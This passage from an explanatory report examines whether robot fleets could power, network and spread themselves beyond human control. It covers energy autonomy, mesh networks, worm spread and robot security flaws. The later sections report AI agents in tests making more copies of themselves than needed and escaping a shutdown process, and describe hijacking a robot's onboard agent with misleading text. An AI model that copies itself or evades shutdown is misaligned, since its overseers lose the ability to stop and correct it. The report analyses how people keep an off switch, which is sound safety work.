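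*Becoming Sustainable, The New Frontier in Soft Robotics* points out that microbial fuel cells also deliver little power for their weight, so they are better suited to light robots than to strong motors. A swimming robot called Row-bot, for example, takes in a mouthful of water, digests what is in it for three minutes, then swims about 20 centimetres to the next mouthful. IEEE Spectrum reports that the swim uses 1.8 joules and leaves a surplus of only about 1 joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple one metre.

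The Energetically Autonomous Tactical Robot (EATR), a US military research project, aimed for much more power by burning plant matter instead of digesting it. Its developer, Robotic Technology Inc., wanted a vehicle that could go on long missions without refuelling. Software would pick out wood chips, dried leaves and other vegetation, and a robotic arm would load them into a furnace. The furnace would drive a steam engine to charge a battery. The vehicle could also use conventional fuels, according to Robotic Technology Inc.'s *EATR*.

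In July 2009 several news outlets reported that EATR could feed on human corpses. The developers denied this and said the robot would be vegetarian, according to Scientific American's *Biomass-Fueled Robot to Chow Down On Veggies, Not People, Makers Insist*. Its software was supposed to reject animal matter, rocks and metal. The exclusion of animal matter depended on the software, since a furnace will burn most dry organic material.

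Renewable Carbon's *Peaceful Diet* reports that by then the engine maker, Cyclone Power Technologies, had connected a compact biomass furnace to a steam generator and produced enough steam for a 16-horsepower engine. The developers still had to work out how the robot would recognise, grab, chop and load plants. They estimated that 1.4 to 5.4 kilograms of dry vegetation would yield one kilowatt-hour. Biodiesel Magazine reported that they expected a prototype in 2011, but they do not appear to have shown a complete vehicle fuelling itself.

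### Power lines and battery stations

Other robots can draw power from the grid without a person plugging them in. *Autonomous Overhead Powerline Recharging for Uninterrupted Drone Operations* (Hoang, Nyboe and colleagues, 2024) describes a 4.3-kilogram drone that recharges from overhead power lines. The drone flies up to a cable and closes a gripper around it. The gripper contains a magnetic core with a coil, and the alternating current in the cable induces a current in the coil, which charges the battery.

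The drone can fly for 7.5 minutes, but recharging takes 346 minutes on a line that carries 100 amperes and, by the team's calculation, 28 minutes at 1,000 amperes. In the longest test, on a line carrying about 300 amperes, the drone completed five cycles of flying and charging in just over two hours, but it used only about a fifth of its battery in each cycle. It landed and took off autonomously, while a person clicked a button to start and stop the charging. The system needs a live line with a strong current but no charging station.

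UBTECH's Walker S2, a humanoid factory robot, can change its own battery, an ability the company announced in July 2025, according to EyeShenzhen's *Walker S2 swaps its own battery without powering down* (2025). The robot has two batteries, so it can run on one while it replaces the other, and UBTECH says a swap takes less than three minutes. The robot no longer needs a person to change its battery, but it still needs a station with charged ones. Battery swapping alone doesn't show that the robot can do useful work around the clock. In 2026, Airbus, one of the buyers, called its use of the robots an "early concept testing phase", according to MERICS.

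### The energy cost of a copy

A simple formula gives the minimum time that a machine needs to collect the energy for a copy:

time per copy = (mass × energy per kilogram) / (power collected − power used)

Suppose a 60-kilogram machine has 15 square metres of solar panels that produce 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. The panels supply 600 watts. If the machine needs 300 watts to run, it has 300 watts left for building a copy of itself. If building takes 100 megajoules per kilogram, a copy takes 6,000 megajoules, which the machine can save up in 20 million seconds, or about 230 days.

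These numbers are illustrative. The formula also leaves out the time it takes to mine, machine and assemble the parts, and it assumes the machine has full matter closure. The table shows the effect of changing one number while the others stay the same.

| Assumption | Power to spare | Time per copy, on energy alone |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 300 W | About 230 days |
| Building takes 50 MJ/kg | 300 W | About 115 days |
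| Building takes 500 MJ/kg | 300 W | About 3.2 years |
| Panels average 30 W/m² | 150 W | About 460 days |
| Machine uses 500 W | 100 W | About 1.9 years |
| Machine uses 600 W | None | Never |

If a machine uses half its solar energy to keep running, a quarter less sunlight halves its surplus and so doubles the time it needs to gather enough energy for a copy. A machine can therefore power itself entirely and still have too little energy left to copy itself.

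The energy needed to build the machine is the hardest number to estimate. Rough textbook values are 20 to 30 megajoules per kilogram for steel made from ore and about 200 for new aluminium, not including shaping the metal into parts. Chips take far more per kilogram. An average of 100 is plausible for a machine that is mostly metal, but this one also has to make 15 square metres of solar panels. On Earth, a silicon panel takes very roughly a year to generate as much energy as its manufacture consumed. The panels in the example generate about 19,000 megajoules a year, three times the energy assumed for building the entire machine. Because the machine can spare only half its power, it would need about two years to collect enough energy for the panels alone. Ordinary glass-covered panels of that area would also weigh more than 60 kilograms. The estimate of 230 days is therefore probably optimistic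 for a machine like this on Earth.

Panels that took less energy to make would shorten the time considerably. Freitas and Merkle describe a 1998 proposal by Ignatiev and colleagues for a remote-controlled rover that would make solar cells out of lunar soil. The rover would use an estimated 300 watt-hours of electricity to make cells with an output of 25 watts, which would generate that much electricity in about 12 hours of sunshine. But the rover would weigh 300 to 400 kilograms, and it would make only solar cells, not more rovers.

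At the same 100 megajoules per kilogram, the robots that already collect their own energy would take a long time to gather enough to build a copy. The FarmDroid weighs 900 kilograms, according to Future Farming's *Robot*. At its best rate of 20 kilowatt-hours a day, it would need about three and a half years, even if it used none of that energy to move or weed. Row-bot, with 1 joule left over every three minutes or so, would need nearly 600 years to collect enough for a single kilogram. On the EATR developers' estimates, a robot would need between 2.3 and 9 tonnes of dry vegetation to supply the energy for a 60-kilogram machine, not counting what it burned while gathering it. Robert Freitas has calculated that heat would also limit replicators that consumed living matter.

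A factory with a 100-kilowatt grid connection could draw the 6,000 megajoules in the example, about 1,670 kilowatt-hours, in 17 hours. Robots that took over existing factories and their power supply could therefore have enough energy to build copies far sooner than robots that relied on their own solar panels.

### Cutting the power

Dependence on the grid also gives people a practical way to stop robots. Field robots with lithium-ion batteries often have to be brought back for recharging, as *Bioinspired robots can foster nature conservation* notes, and a Walker S2 would stop once its stations ran out of charged batteries. People can stop such machines by switching off the chargers and waiting, without having to find them, catch them or get past their security. At the desert mine, the lost key would matter much less if the machines had to return to a charging point that the company controlled.

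Cutting grid power can stop robots from copying themselves even if they run on sunlight. If their parts come from a foundry and a chip plant on the grid, the robots could keep moving after a power cut, but they would soon run out of new parts.

Cutting off the power works best when the robots have their own supply. An operator can switch off the charging stations in a warehouse without affecting anyone else. But if a drone can recharge by landing on any live power line, the operator has to switch off the line, which also cuts power to the homes and hospitals it serves. Charging stations could also spread along the lines. *AERIAL-CORE* (2024) describes a lightweight station for inspection drones that sits on a high-voltage line and draws energy from the line's magnetic field.

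Solar panels weaken the dependence further. A solar robot with a flat battery may, like the FarmDroid, start again when the sun comes up, so people would have to cover, remove or break its panels to stop it. A robot that could also burn plants or ordinary fuel would be harder still to cut off from energy. Engineers have a good commercial reason to develop all of these options, because owners earn nothing from a robot while it waits for a charge. Designers who wanted to keep the dependence would have to build it in, for example by making the machines need an artificial fuel that they could not find in nature.

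If AI systems ran the power stations and switching equipment, and robots maintained them, people could lose the ability to shut off the grid even though the machines still depended on it entirely.

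## What does a mesh network add to a group of robots?

People who can't cut off a fleet's power may still be able to switch off the computer that directs it or the radio mast that carries its messages. In a mesh network, the robots relay messages to each other, so they don't need the mast, but they may still need a central computer to assign their tasks.

### How a message finds its way

Mesh networks find routes in several ways. In one common method, a robot looks for a route only when it has something to send. Suppose robot A has a message for robot F, which is beyond the range of its radio:

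1. A broadcasts a request for a route to F.
2. Each robot that receives the request for the first time repeats it and records which neighbour it came from.
3. When the request reaches F, F sends a reply, which retraces the recorded steps, say through D and B.
4. A sends its message to B, B passes it to D, and D passes it to F.

Each robot only has to store the next step of a route, so none needs a map of the whole network. The robots also send short signals at regular intervals to show they are still there. If D breaks down, B stops receiving its signals and alerts A, which broadcasts a new request. The next route might run through C and E. In other meshes, neighbours constantly exchange lists of the devices they can reach. Routes are then ready in advance, but the lists take up radio time even when no device has a message to send.

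If no chain of working robots connects A and F, neither method helps unless some of the robots move. *Swarm Relays* (2019) describes robots that form a chain between a starting point and a target, using only information from their neighbours. When one robot fails, the others close the gap. The team simulated up to 100 robots and tested small groups of real ones. The real robots completed the chain in every run, in an average of about 40 seconds for flying robots and about 100 seconds for ground robots.

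A military project shows why engineers might choose a mesh over a hub. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes a swarm that the defence company Northrop Grumman built for OFFSET, a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). At first, the robots connected to fixed Wi-Fi access points. Staff had to survey each site and install the equipment before an exercise, and concrete buildings still blocked the signal across large areas. After the team switched to a mesh, a robot near a building could relay messages for one inside it, and the robots could keep communicating if a radio on the ground failed.

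### Joint behaviour from local rules

Researchers at Harvard University developed Kilobots, robots about 3 centimetres across that slide over a table on vibrating legs. They communicate by bouncing infrared light off the table, with a range of about 10 centimetres. A Kilobot can estimate a neighbour's distance but not its direction. In 2014, the researchers reported that 1,024 Kilobots had arranged themselves into shapes chosen in advance.

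Every robot in the crowd had the same program and a picture of the shape. The researchers placed four specially programmed robots beside the crowd to mark where the shape should begin, and these broadcast the number zero. Each of the others added one to the lowest number it received and broadcast the result, so the numbers rose with distance from the starting point. A robot compared its number with its neighbours' to tell whether it was on the outer edge of the crowd and free to move. Robots on the edge set off at random moments, to avoid congestion, and followed the edge round to the starting point.

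A moving robot could calculate its position from its distances to three or more nearby stationary robots that already knew theirs. After entering the shape, it kept moving until it was about to leave again or reached a stationary robot with the same number. It then stopped permanently and became a reference point for later arrivals, and the shape filled up layer by layer.

The robots formed each shape in about 12 hours, without human intervention. Some motors stuck and some robots got pushed out of place, but their neighbours could detect both faults from unexpected changes in distance. A stuck robot could then restart its motors or signal the others to go around it. Traffic jams still formed behind slow robots, and small position errors warped one of the finished shapes.

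The Kilobots had no central controller, but people had chosen the shape and written the rules, and no robot could change either. Taranta and colleagues point out that the Kilobots also had no mesh network in the strict sense, because a Kilobot does not relay messages to robots beyond the sender's range. The numbers spread through the crowd because each robot calculated a new number from what its neighbours sent.

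In an interview for The Engineer's *Hive hopes*, Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory says he expects this kind of control to tolerate many failures because no single robot is essential. He says its main drawback is that engineers don't know how to guarantee that a swarm will never do the wrong thing. Simulations are a poor guide because small differences between real robots, such as wheels that aren't perfectly round, affect how the group behaves.

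The Northrop Grumman swarm had a mesh but kept a central decision-maker. The operator's software announced jobs over the network, each robot replied with a bid based on its distance, battery and condition, and the software chose among the bids. Taranta and colleagues preferred this design because it gave the operator more control and reduced radio traffic. Many other multi-robot systems combine a mesh with a central computer, according to *Swarm-Enabling Technology for Multi-Robot Systems* (2017). Switching off that computer would stop the robots from receiving new jobs, though they could still exchange messages.

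The central computer can be replaced, however. In one exercise, another company, Heron Systems, replaced the bidding software with auctions that the robots ran among themselves. A robot could then take on a job without contact with the operator, as long as it could reach other robots. The Northrop Grumman team also kept a separate emergency radio channel that would make every aircraft land at once. A network without a hub can therefore still have an off switch, but designers have to add one.

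### How many devices make a network

A mesh works only if its devices are close enough together. Suppose someone scatters radios at random over a plain, and each can reach any other within a distance r. When there are few radios, they form small, isolated clusters. As the number rises, the clusters grow, and at a certain density they merge into one network that stretches across the whole plain. This density is the percolation threshold:

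density ≈ 4.5 / (πr²)

The area within range of one device is πr², so the formula means that each device has about 4.5 others in range on average. An average of one or two would not be enough, because a device's neighbours are often in range of each other, so many links only connect devices within the same cluster. At a range of 100 metres, the threshold is about 144 devices per square kilometre. Doubling the range reduces the threshold to a quarter.

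At the threshold, where devices have an average of 4.5 neighbours, about one device in 90 has none. Connecting nearly every device in a network of 15,000 would take an average of almost ten neighbours, or about twice the density.

*IoT Goes Nuclear*, by Ronen, O'Flynn and colleagues, applied the same mathematics to a worm that spreads between smart lamps. An infected lamp could pass the worm by short-range radio to any compatible lamp nearby, even one in another household. Disconnecting a building from the internet would not stop the worm, because it does not need an internet connection. Above the threshold, a single infected lamp could start a chain reaction across a city, while below it the worm would die out in one neighbourhood.

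The team tested the necessary steps on real Philips Hue lamps, using a harmless change to the lamps' software, but did not release a worm. They calculated how a worm would spread across a city, treating Paris as a flat, roughly circular area of 105 square kilometres with lamps at random locations, and assuming that one lamp could infect another up to 100 metres away. This gave a threshold of about 15,000 lamps, which agrees with the formula above (144 × 105 is about 15,100).

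The estimate depends heavily on the lamps' radio range. ZigBee, the radio standard they use, has an advertised range of 70 metres indoors and 400 metres outdoors, but Philips engineers told the team that it could be less than 30 metres in a dense city.

| Range | Threshold per km² | Lamps needed in Paris |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | About 1,600 | About 168,000 |
| 70 m | About 290 | About 31,000 |
| 100 m | About 144 | About 15,000 |
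| 400 m | About 9 | About 940 |

Ronen and colleagues thought Paris almost certainly had more than 15,000 lamps already, but they inferred this from the product's popularity and had no count for the city. If the engineers were right about the range, the worm would have needed more than eleven times as many lamps to cross Paris. Real lamps also cluster in homes and offices rather than being scattered at random. The study is therefore good evidence that such a worm could spread from lamp to lamp, but weaker evidence that it would have crossed Paris. Ronen and colleagues say Philips fixed the vulnerability after they reported it. Whether worms could spread similarly through robots already on sale depends on those robots' security.

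The threshold also gives a rough idea of how many robots a fleet can lose before its network breaks up. If 300 robots per square kilometre are scattered at random, each with a range of 100 metres, people would have to disable about half of them to bring the density below the threshold of 144. With 160 robots per square kilometre, disabling a tenth would be enough. But robots that can move don't have to stay at random positions. A hundred of them could form a line 10 kilometres long, although the line would break if one failed and the others didn't close the gap. With a radio range of 1 kilometre, the threshold is only about 1.4 robots per square kilometre, so even a thinly spread mining fleet could stay connected.

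### What a mesh cannot fix

Adding robots shortens the gaps between radios but adds traffic to the same frequencies. When the Northrop Grumman team switched to a mesh, its standard messaging software became practically unusable with more than a few tens of robots. So many radios were transmitting at once that messages got lost, and resending them made the congestion worse. The team had to write its own software, which lets a robot send one message to the whole group instead of a separate copy to each of 200 others. The software also doesn't resend unimportant messages.

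Better software can't remove the limit altogether. In 2000, Piyush Gupta and P. R. Kumar proved that when devices at fixed random locations each send messages to a randomly chosen partner, the capacity per device falls at least as fast as the square root of the number of devices rises. With a hundred times as many devices, each has at most about a tenth of the capacity, because it spends more time relaying messages for others. Robots that communicate mostly with their neighbours avoid much of this problem, which is one reason local rules suit large swarms.

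Relaying also takes time. A message that crosses 10 kilometres in steps of 100 metres needs about a hundred transmissions. If each takes a hundredth of a second, the message arrives after one second. That delay is short enough for choosing the next place to dig, but too long for preventing two drones from colliding, so the drones have to avoid collisions locally.

Walls, distance and other transmitters can still cut robots off. *Heterogeneous Ground-Air Autonomous Vehicle Networking in Austere Environments* (2022) reports on four robots that explored an underground course in a DARPA competition. Their mesh kept them in contact for most of the course, and most messages arrived close to the expected time, but at times a robot had no connection. In *ASAP-MO* (2025), ordinary Wi-Fi in the same building interfered with the robots' signals. Deliberate jamming can block a much larger area, and a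 mesh can route messages around that area only if enough devices outside it still form a path.

When a network splits, its members can also lose their agreement about what to do. Twelve mining machines, for example, might share a list of who digs where. If a hill cuts them into groups of seven and five, neither group can tell whether the other has broken down or is just out of contact. If both groups keep changing the list, they may send machines to the same site. The designers could allow changes only in a group that contains more than half the machines, so the seven could keep updating the list while the five waited. But if the network split into three groups of four, all three would have to wait.

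How a fleet responds when its network splits affects how easily people can stop it. If the machines wait until they can reach a majority of the fleet, breaking the network into small enough pieces will stop them from taking on new work. A fleet that carries on in separate groups is more reliable for its owner, but breaking up the network doesn't stop it, and a valid order to halt might reach only one group.

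### Swarms in trials and in war

The Northrop Grumman swarm had its last OFFSET exercise in November 2021, at a mock town in Fort Campbell on the Kentucky–Tennessee border. One operator controlled 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground, with help from a team that included a commander, an engineer who monitored the robots' condition, a field operations officer and eight or nine support staff. The operator had to mark trees by hand as places to avoid, and the ground vehicles could not steer precisely enough to enter buildings by themselves.

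Another team designed its system for one operator and up to 250 vehicles, according to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023). DARPA kept the launch area small so that teams would have to deal with the practical problems of launching a large swarm.

*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studies the strain on the person supervising a swarm, using the OFFSET exercises, which had simulated weapons and targets. IEEE Spectrum reports that in one particularly demanding exercise, operators of more than 100 vehicles were overloaded about 3 per cent of the time. Adams said the estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*.

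Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), an August assessment on a Ukrainian military news site, reports that Ukraine's combat swarms currently consist of three to 25 coordinated drones. With Styx, a system made by the company Swarmer, an operator sets the mission and target area. The drones can then divide up reconnaissance and attack roles, adjust their routes and respond to losses without a separate command for each decision.

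Russia sends hundreds of attack drones at once, but they generally follow routes assigned before launch. Militarnyi found no public evidence that they divide up targets or reorganise an attack in flight, so it counts these attacks as large salvos, not swarms. Some Russian decoys may serve as radio relays, which would connect the drones in a salvo but wouldn't mean they make decisions together. Drones don't need to coordinate with each other to do serious damage, because people can plan the attack in advance. In June 2025, after 18 months of planning, Ukraine hit Russian air bases with 117 drones it had hidden deep inside Russia.

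The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a system for supply flights that was already in use at the front in November. The operator marks an area on a map, and software calculates routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS, but the operator still flies each one manually for the last few minutes. The ministry, which is promoting the technology, says that one of the first battalions to use the system doubled its deliveries within a month.

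A formula that Taranta and colleagues take from earlier research gives the number of robots that one person can handle:

robots per operator = (time a robot can work alone + time it needs attention) / time it needs attention

If a drone flies alone for 27 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of manual control, one operator can handle ten drones, as long as their manual periods don't overlap. Cutting the manual period to one minute would raise the number to 28. As manual time approaches zero, the number of operators no longer limits the size of the fleet, and the fleet could fly without an operator.

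Ukraine's forces use more than 70 systems based on AI and computer vision, but an operator still makes the final decision on targets, according to the Ukrainian news site Focus, which summarises a Business Insider report. The line between the operator's decisions and the software's may be less clear in practice, because the defence ministry says it trusts algorithms with tasks up to and including "autonomous" strikes. Ark Robotics, which supplies the military, is developing software to run thousands of drones and ground robots with minimal human involvement, but this capability is not yet in use.

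Commercial fleets are already much larger, and they depend more on central control. Drone light shows have flown more than 10,000 aircraft at once from a single computer, on paths planned in advance. Amazon passed a million warehouse robots in 2025, spread over hundreds of sites, with central software directing their traffic. Owners have little reason to give up central control, because a computer with a good connection to every robot can usually plan better routes than the robots could among themselves.

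## Can the spread run through robots that already exist, and does security prevent it?

Amazon's million warehouse robots already have motors, batteries and radios, so software that took control of them would not need mines, foundries or chip plants to build robots. Good security would keep such software out, but researchers have found serious security flaws in many robots on sale, and one researcher has made one hacked humanoid attack another.

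### Hours instead of months

Suppose 10,000 robots have the same flaw and a worm gets into one of them. At first, almost every robot the worm reaches is clean. Later it keeps reaching robots that already carry it, so the spread slows down:

new infections per hour = β × I × (1 − I/N)

Here N is the number of robots with the flaw, I is the number infected so far, and β is the number of other robots each infected one reaches per hour. Starting from one robot, the worm infects half of the N robots in about ln(N − 1)/β hours, where ln is the natural logarithm.

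If each infected robot reaches one other per hour, half of the 10,000 have the worm after about 9 hours and 99 per cent after 14. At one per day, the worm takes 9 and 14 days. Fleet size makes little difference. At one robot per hour, the worm would infect half of a fleet of one million in 14 hours.

Building robots takes far longer than infecting existing ones. Even at its target speed, UBTECH's line would have to run day and night for almost ten weeks to make 10,000. The solar-powered machine, which needed 230 days to collect the energy for a copy, would take more than eight years to multiply from one to 10,000. However, the worm can't replace destroyed robots as a factory can.

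The formula also assumes that every robot can reach every other. Bluetooth usually works over tens of metres at most. If the robots were split among 200 separate warehouses, with 50 in each, a Bluetooth worm would infect the first warehouse within hours and then stop, unless someone moved an infected robot or the worm could also spread over the internet. Like the smart-lamp worm, it needs enough vulnerable devices close together. It also dies out if owners remove it so quickly that each infected robot infects, on average, fewer than one other.

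### The Unitree flaws

Unitree is a Chinese company whose walking robots are cheap enough for many laboratories and some police forces. On 20 September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw they called UniPwn in its Go2 and B2 robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids. The flaw was in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to put a new robot on their Wi-Fi, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. All these robots used the same built-in encryption keys, so anyone who knew the keys could take complete control of any of them within Bluetooth range.

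Makris and Finisterre said that an infected robot could automatically look for others nearby and take them over. Their published demonstration only restarted a robot. The takeover was therefore well supported, but they had not publicly shown it spreading from robot to robot, which was a reasonable inference.

The researchers first contacted Unitree in May 2025, and in July the company indicated that a fix might take years, according to the timeline in AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a notice from a group of security researchers. Then it stopped replying. On 29 September, after the flaw had become news, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. AHA! found on 7 October that recent updates had not fixed the problem, and nobody appears to have confirmed a complete fix since. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the record kept by Spain's cybersecurity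 agency, says that Unitree's models all use software derived from the same original code. This helps to explain why one flaw affected both robot dogs and humanoids.

Other researchers soon found more ways to break into the robots. At a Chaos Computer Club event in December 2025, Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao described flaws in their Bluetooth, long-range radio and cloud services. The researchers also took control by feeding misleading text to the onboard AI agent. In February 2026 the US National Vulnerability Database recorded another Go2 flaw, which could leave an intruder's code in place after a restart (NVD's *CVE-2026-27509* (2026)).

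The best evidence for spread between humanoids came in August 2026, when Olivier Laflamme published a new way to take over a G1 through Bluetooth. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that he had worked on the robot for about three months. He reproduced the flaws on four G1 EDU robots, according to Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026). He also had one hacked G1 attack another in the same room. The test shows that an attack can pass from one robot to another, but a chain of two is little evidence of how far a worm would spread in a warehouse or across a city.

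This time Unitree cooperated, and in July, before Laflamme published, it fixed the part of the problem in its cloud service. An attacker now needs the owner's account or a key obtained before the fix, Хакер reports. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), a 1 September update to the robot's own software reportedly blocks the rest of the attack, although Laflamme had not checked it.

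### One cloud, many robots

A flaw in a maker's cloud service can expose far more robots than a Bluetooth worm could reach, and the robots don't have to be near each other. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes a researcher who found that he could use the digital credentials from one Shark robot vacuum to send commands to others. He took control only of vacuums he had bought. But when he watched one region of the cloud service for 24 hours, he saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers, and about 674,000 of those devices sent a reply associated with the command feature. An attacker would not have needed a worm to spread between the vacuums, because the cloud service already connected them.

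SharkNinja, the manufacturer, could also repair the flaw for everyone at once, and had done so by 20 July 2026 without owners having to install anything. A flaw in the robot itself has to be fixed on each machine separately. In 2026 Universal Robots, which makes robot arms for factories, released a patch for a flaw that could give an intruder on the same network full control of an arm. TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot* points out that the patch does nothing until someone installs it. US authorities knew of no attacks that had used the flaw.

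In December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched a database of known weaknesses. Of 255 flaws specific to robots, attackers could exploit 167 over a network without a login or any action by the user, and only 127 had a confirmed fix. By comparison, 90 per cent of the flaws in AI software had a confirmed fix. The figures don't show how many robots are vulnerable, and some makers may have repaired flaws without announcing it. Still, they give little reason to expect security alone to stop a well-made worm today.

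### Can AI agents copy themselves?

A worm follows a program written in advance, so it usually fails against a device that its author didn't foresee. An AI agent, a language model connected to tools that let it act on a computer, might work out how to break into an unfamiliar robot. It would be harder to stop if it could also copy itself.

The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench, published in April 2025, divides self-replication into stages: obtaining computers and money, getting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), installing a copy and keeping it running. It has 86 tasks in 20 groups. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a better than even chance in 15 of the groups of succeeding within ten attempts, or in 9 if only the hardest tasks counted. The models could rent computers and write programs that spread, but they had trouble passing identity checks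 and setting up copies that lasted. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat. In December 2025 it reported success rates above 60 per cent for two newer models. RepliBench tests the stages separately, so a high score doesn't show that a model could complete them all in a row without being caught.

RepliBench measures what models can do when asked. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, tested whether agents would copy themselves without being told to. The agents ran an online service on a cluster of computers and had to keep response times below 50 milliseconds as demand rose and fell. They could start more copies of themselves to share the work. Each of the 21 models had ten trials. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen2.5-72B both started copies in every trial, but Qwen always started more than the job required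 and Claude never did.

In a second test, the agent had orders to keep its service available while an automatic process kept shutting down its copies to free up resources. Starting more copies in the same place did not help, because the process shut those down too. The agent had to set up a separate installation that the process did not cover. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, report that 18 of the 21 models started a copy in at least one trial, but only seven ever set up the separate installation. The table compares some of the results, as percentages of trials.

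| Model | Made more copies than needed under heavy demand | Made more than three copies when facing shutdown | Escaped the shutdown process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% | 40% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 70% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10% | 80% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 60% | 20% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B (without reasoning) | 100% | 70% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 0% | 0% |

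The models' ranking almost reverses between the two tests. A model that looks restrained in one situation can make far too many copies in another, so a single test is a poor basis for calling a model safe. Instructions didn't reliably prevent copying either. When Zhang and colleagues told agents in the first test not to use more of the cluster's resources, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped making copies, but Claude Sonnet 4 still made them in every trial. Each result comes from only ten trials, so small differences mean little. For example, agents that reasoned before acting made fewer unnecessary copies, but for the two Qwen3 models the difference was only two trials in ten.

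These agents already had permission to start programs on the cluster and did not break into anything. An engineer with the same orders would probably have started extra copies too. Some of the copies cannot have included the whole agent, because only Anthropic and OpenAI hold the weights of Claude and GPT-4o. A new copy of an agent based on either must have used the company's model over a network. The models also date from 2024 to mid-2025 and are well behind the best ones now. The tests are good evidence that an ordinary order to keep a service running can lead an agent to copy itself, but much weaker evidence about whether agents could spread through computers whose owners want to keep them out.

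### When the model does not fit in the robot

A model with 500 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte at two bytes per parameter, so a robot with 16 gigabytes of memory cannot run it. Sending the file to a bigger computer would take about nine days at 10 megabits per second, a slow home upload speed.

Small models can fit on a robot's own computer. A model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte per parameter, takes up about 4 gigabytes. In the Shanghai tests, Qwen3-8B, a model of this size, could start copies under heavy demand in at least 80 per cent of trials, but it never escaped the shutdown process. For now, a robot that carried its whole AI with it would probably have to use a less capable one.

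An agent can also copy itself without copying the model. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from 2026, uses the example of OpenClaw, a free program for running AI agents. OpenClaw agents differ from one another in a few text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, which contain each agent's instructions, personality and memory. Anyone can download the rest of the program, and the language model runs elsewhere. To copy itself, the agent rents a server, installs OpenClaw, sends the files across and starts the program. The files would take less than a second to send over a connection that would take nine days to send the weights. RepliBench also covers this form of copying.

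According to the essay, this will probably happen before models start copying their own weights, because it takes much less skill. An agent can also edit its own files. If the copies differ, those better at finding money and servers will become more common, even if nobody intended it. This prediction about the copies rests on an analogy with evolution, not on an experiment.

Such an agent depends on more people than a worm does. The hosting company can switch off its server, the model's provider can refuse its requests, and banks can block its payments. The author replies that the agent could change providers, pay in cryptocurrency or use a freely available model. Even so, the author compares the likely harm to that of computer viruses and considers it much less serious than a powerful model escaping with its weights.

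The argument is about servers, but it also applies to robots, with one important change. For a robot that asks a distant model what to do, the model is like a vitamin part. If people cut the connection or the provider blocks the requests, the robot can no longer plan. It may still move, because ordinary onboard software controls its balance and motors. A fleet could avoid this dependence by running the model on a few large computers of its own, reached through the mesh network, but people could then search for those computers.

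An agent small enough to run on a robot could also attack other computers on the same network. *Los robots humanoides usados por las fuerzas de seguridad pueden ser fácilmente* (Piacente, 2026) describes an audit of the Unitree G1 humanoid in which a team led by Víctor Mayoral-Vilches reported that it could install an AI agent on the robot that moved from exploring its surroundings to preparing attacks. The robot would be useful to an attacker mainly because its owner had brought it inside the building and connected it to the Wi-Fi.

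### Locks that work against the owner

The usual remedy for all of these flaws is stronger security, which is the right defense against hijackers. In a well-protected fleet, the controller digitally signs every command with a private key, and each robot checks the signature with a matching public key, which can't produce signatures. A thief who captures one robot and reads everything in its memory therefore still can't give orders to the others. Encryption stops outsiders from reading the fleet's messages, and tamper-resistant hardware blocks software that lacks a valid signature.

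But a signature only proves that the sender has the private key. If intruders get in and replace the public keys with their own, the check that used to block them makes the fleet reject its owner's commands. The police could take a robot apart and still not learn how to stop the rest, because each robot holds only the public key. In the desert mine, the machines obey no one even though nobody has stolen the key.

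Some of the disclosed flaws would let intruders shut owners out. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that malware on a Unitree robot could secretly block software updates, including the maker's fixes. A flaw in the Vision 60, a robot dog that armed forces use, could let an attacker on the local network cut off the operator and keep them from regaining control. The official notice listed no fix, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.

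Security flaws can also help a robot's owner. Mayoral-Vilches advised Unitree's customers to use an isolated Wi-Fi network and turn off Bluetooth in the short term, but added, "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real." At the desert mine, an old flaw might be the only way left to send a stop command. That is unreliable, because a competent hijacker closes the flaw after getting in. The Mirai botnet, which took over hundreds of thousands of internet cameras and routers in 2016, shut down their remote-login services to keep rival malware out.

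### Who holds the keys

Whether anyone can recover a hijacked or abandoned fleet depends largely on who had the keys beforehand.

| Who can authorise commands | Who could stop the fleet | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone with a key built into every robot | Owner, maker or a stranger | One leaked key opens every robot, as with Unitree in 2025 |
| The maker's cloud service | The maker, or a court that orders it to act | One mistake in the cloud exposes the whole fleet, as with Shark |
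| The owner alone | The owner | If the owner loses the key, no one can, as at the desert mine |
| Several parties together | Any large enough group of them | They may act too slowly, or conspire |

Each of Unitree's G1 robots had a secret key in an encrypted package that only the company's cloud service could decrypt, so a stolen package should have been useless. The encryption worked as designed, but until July 2026 the service would decrypt the package for anyone with a free account, without checking whether they owned the robot, as Paganini explains.

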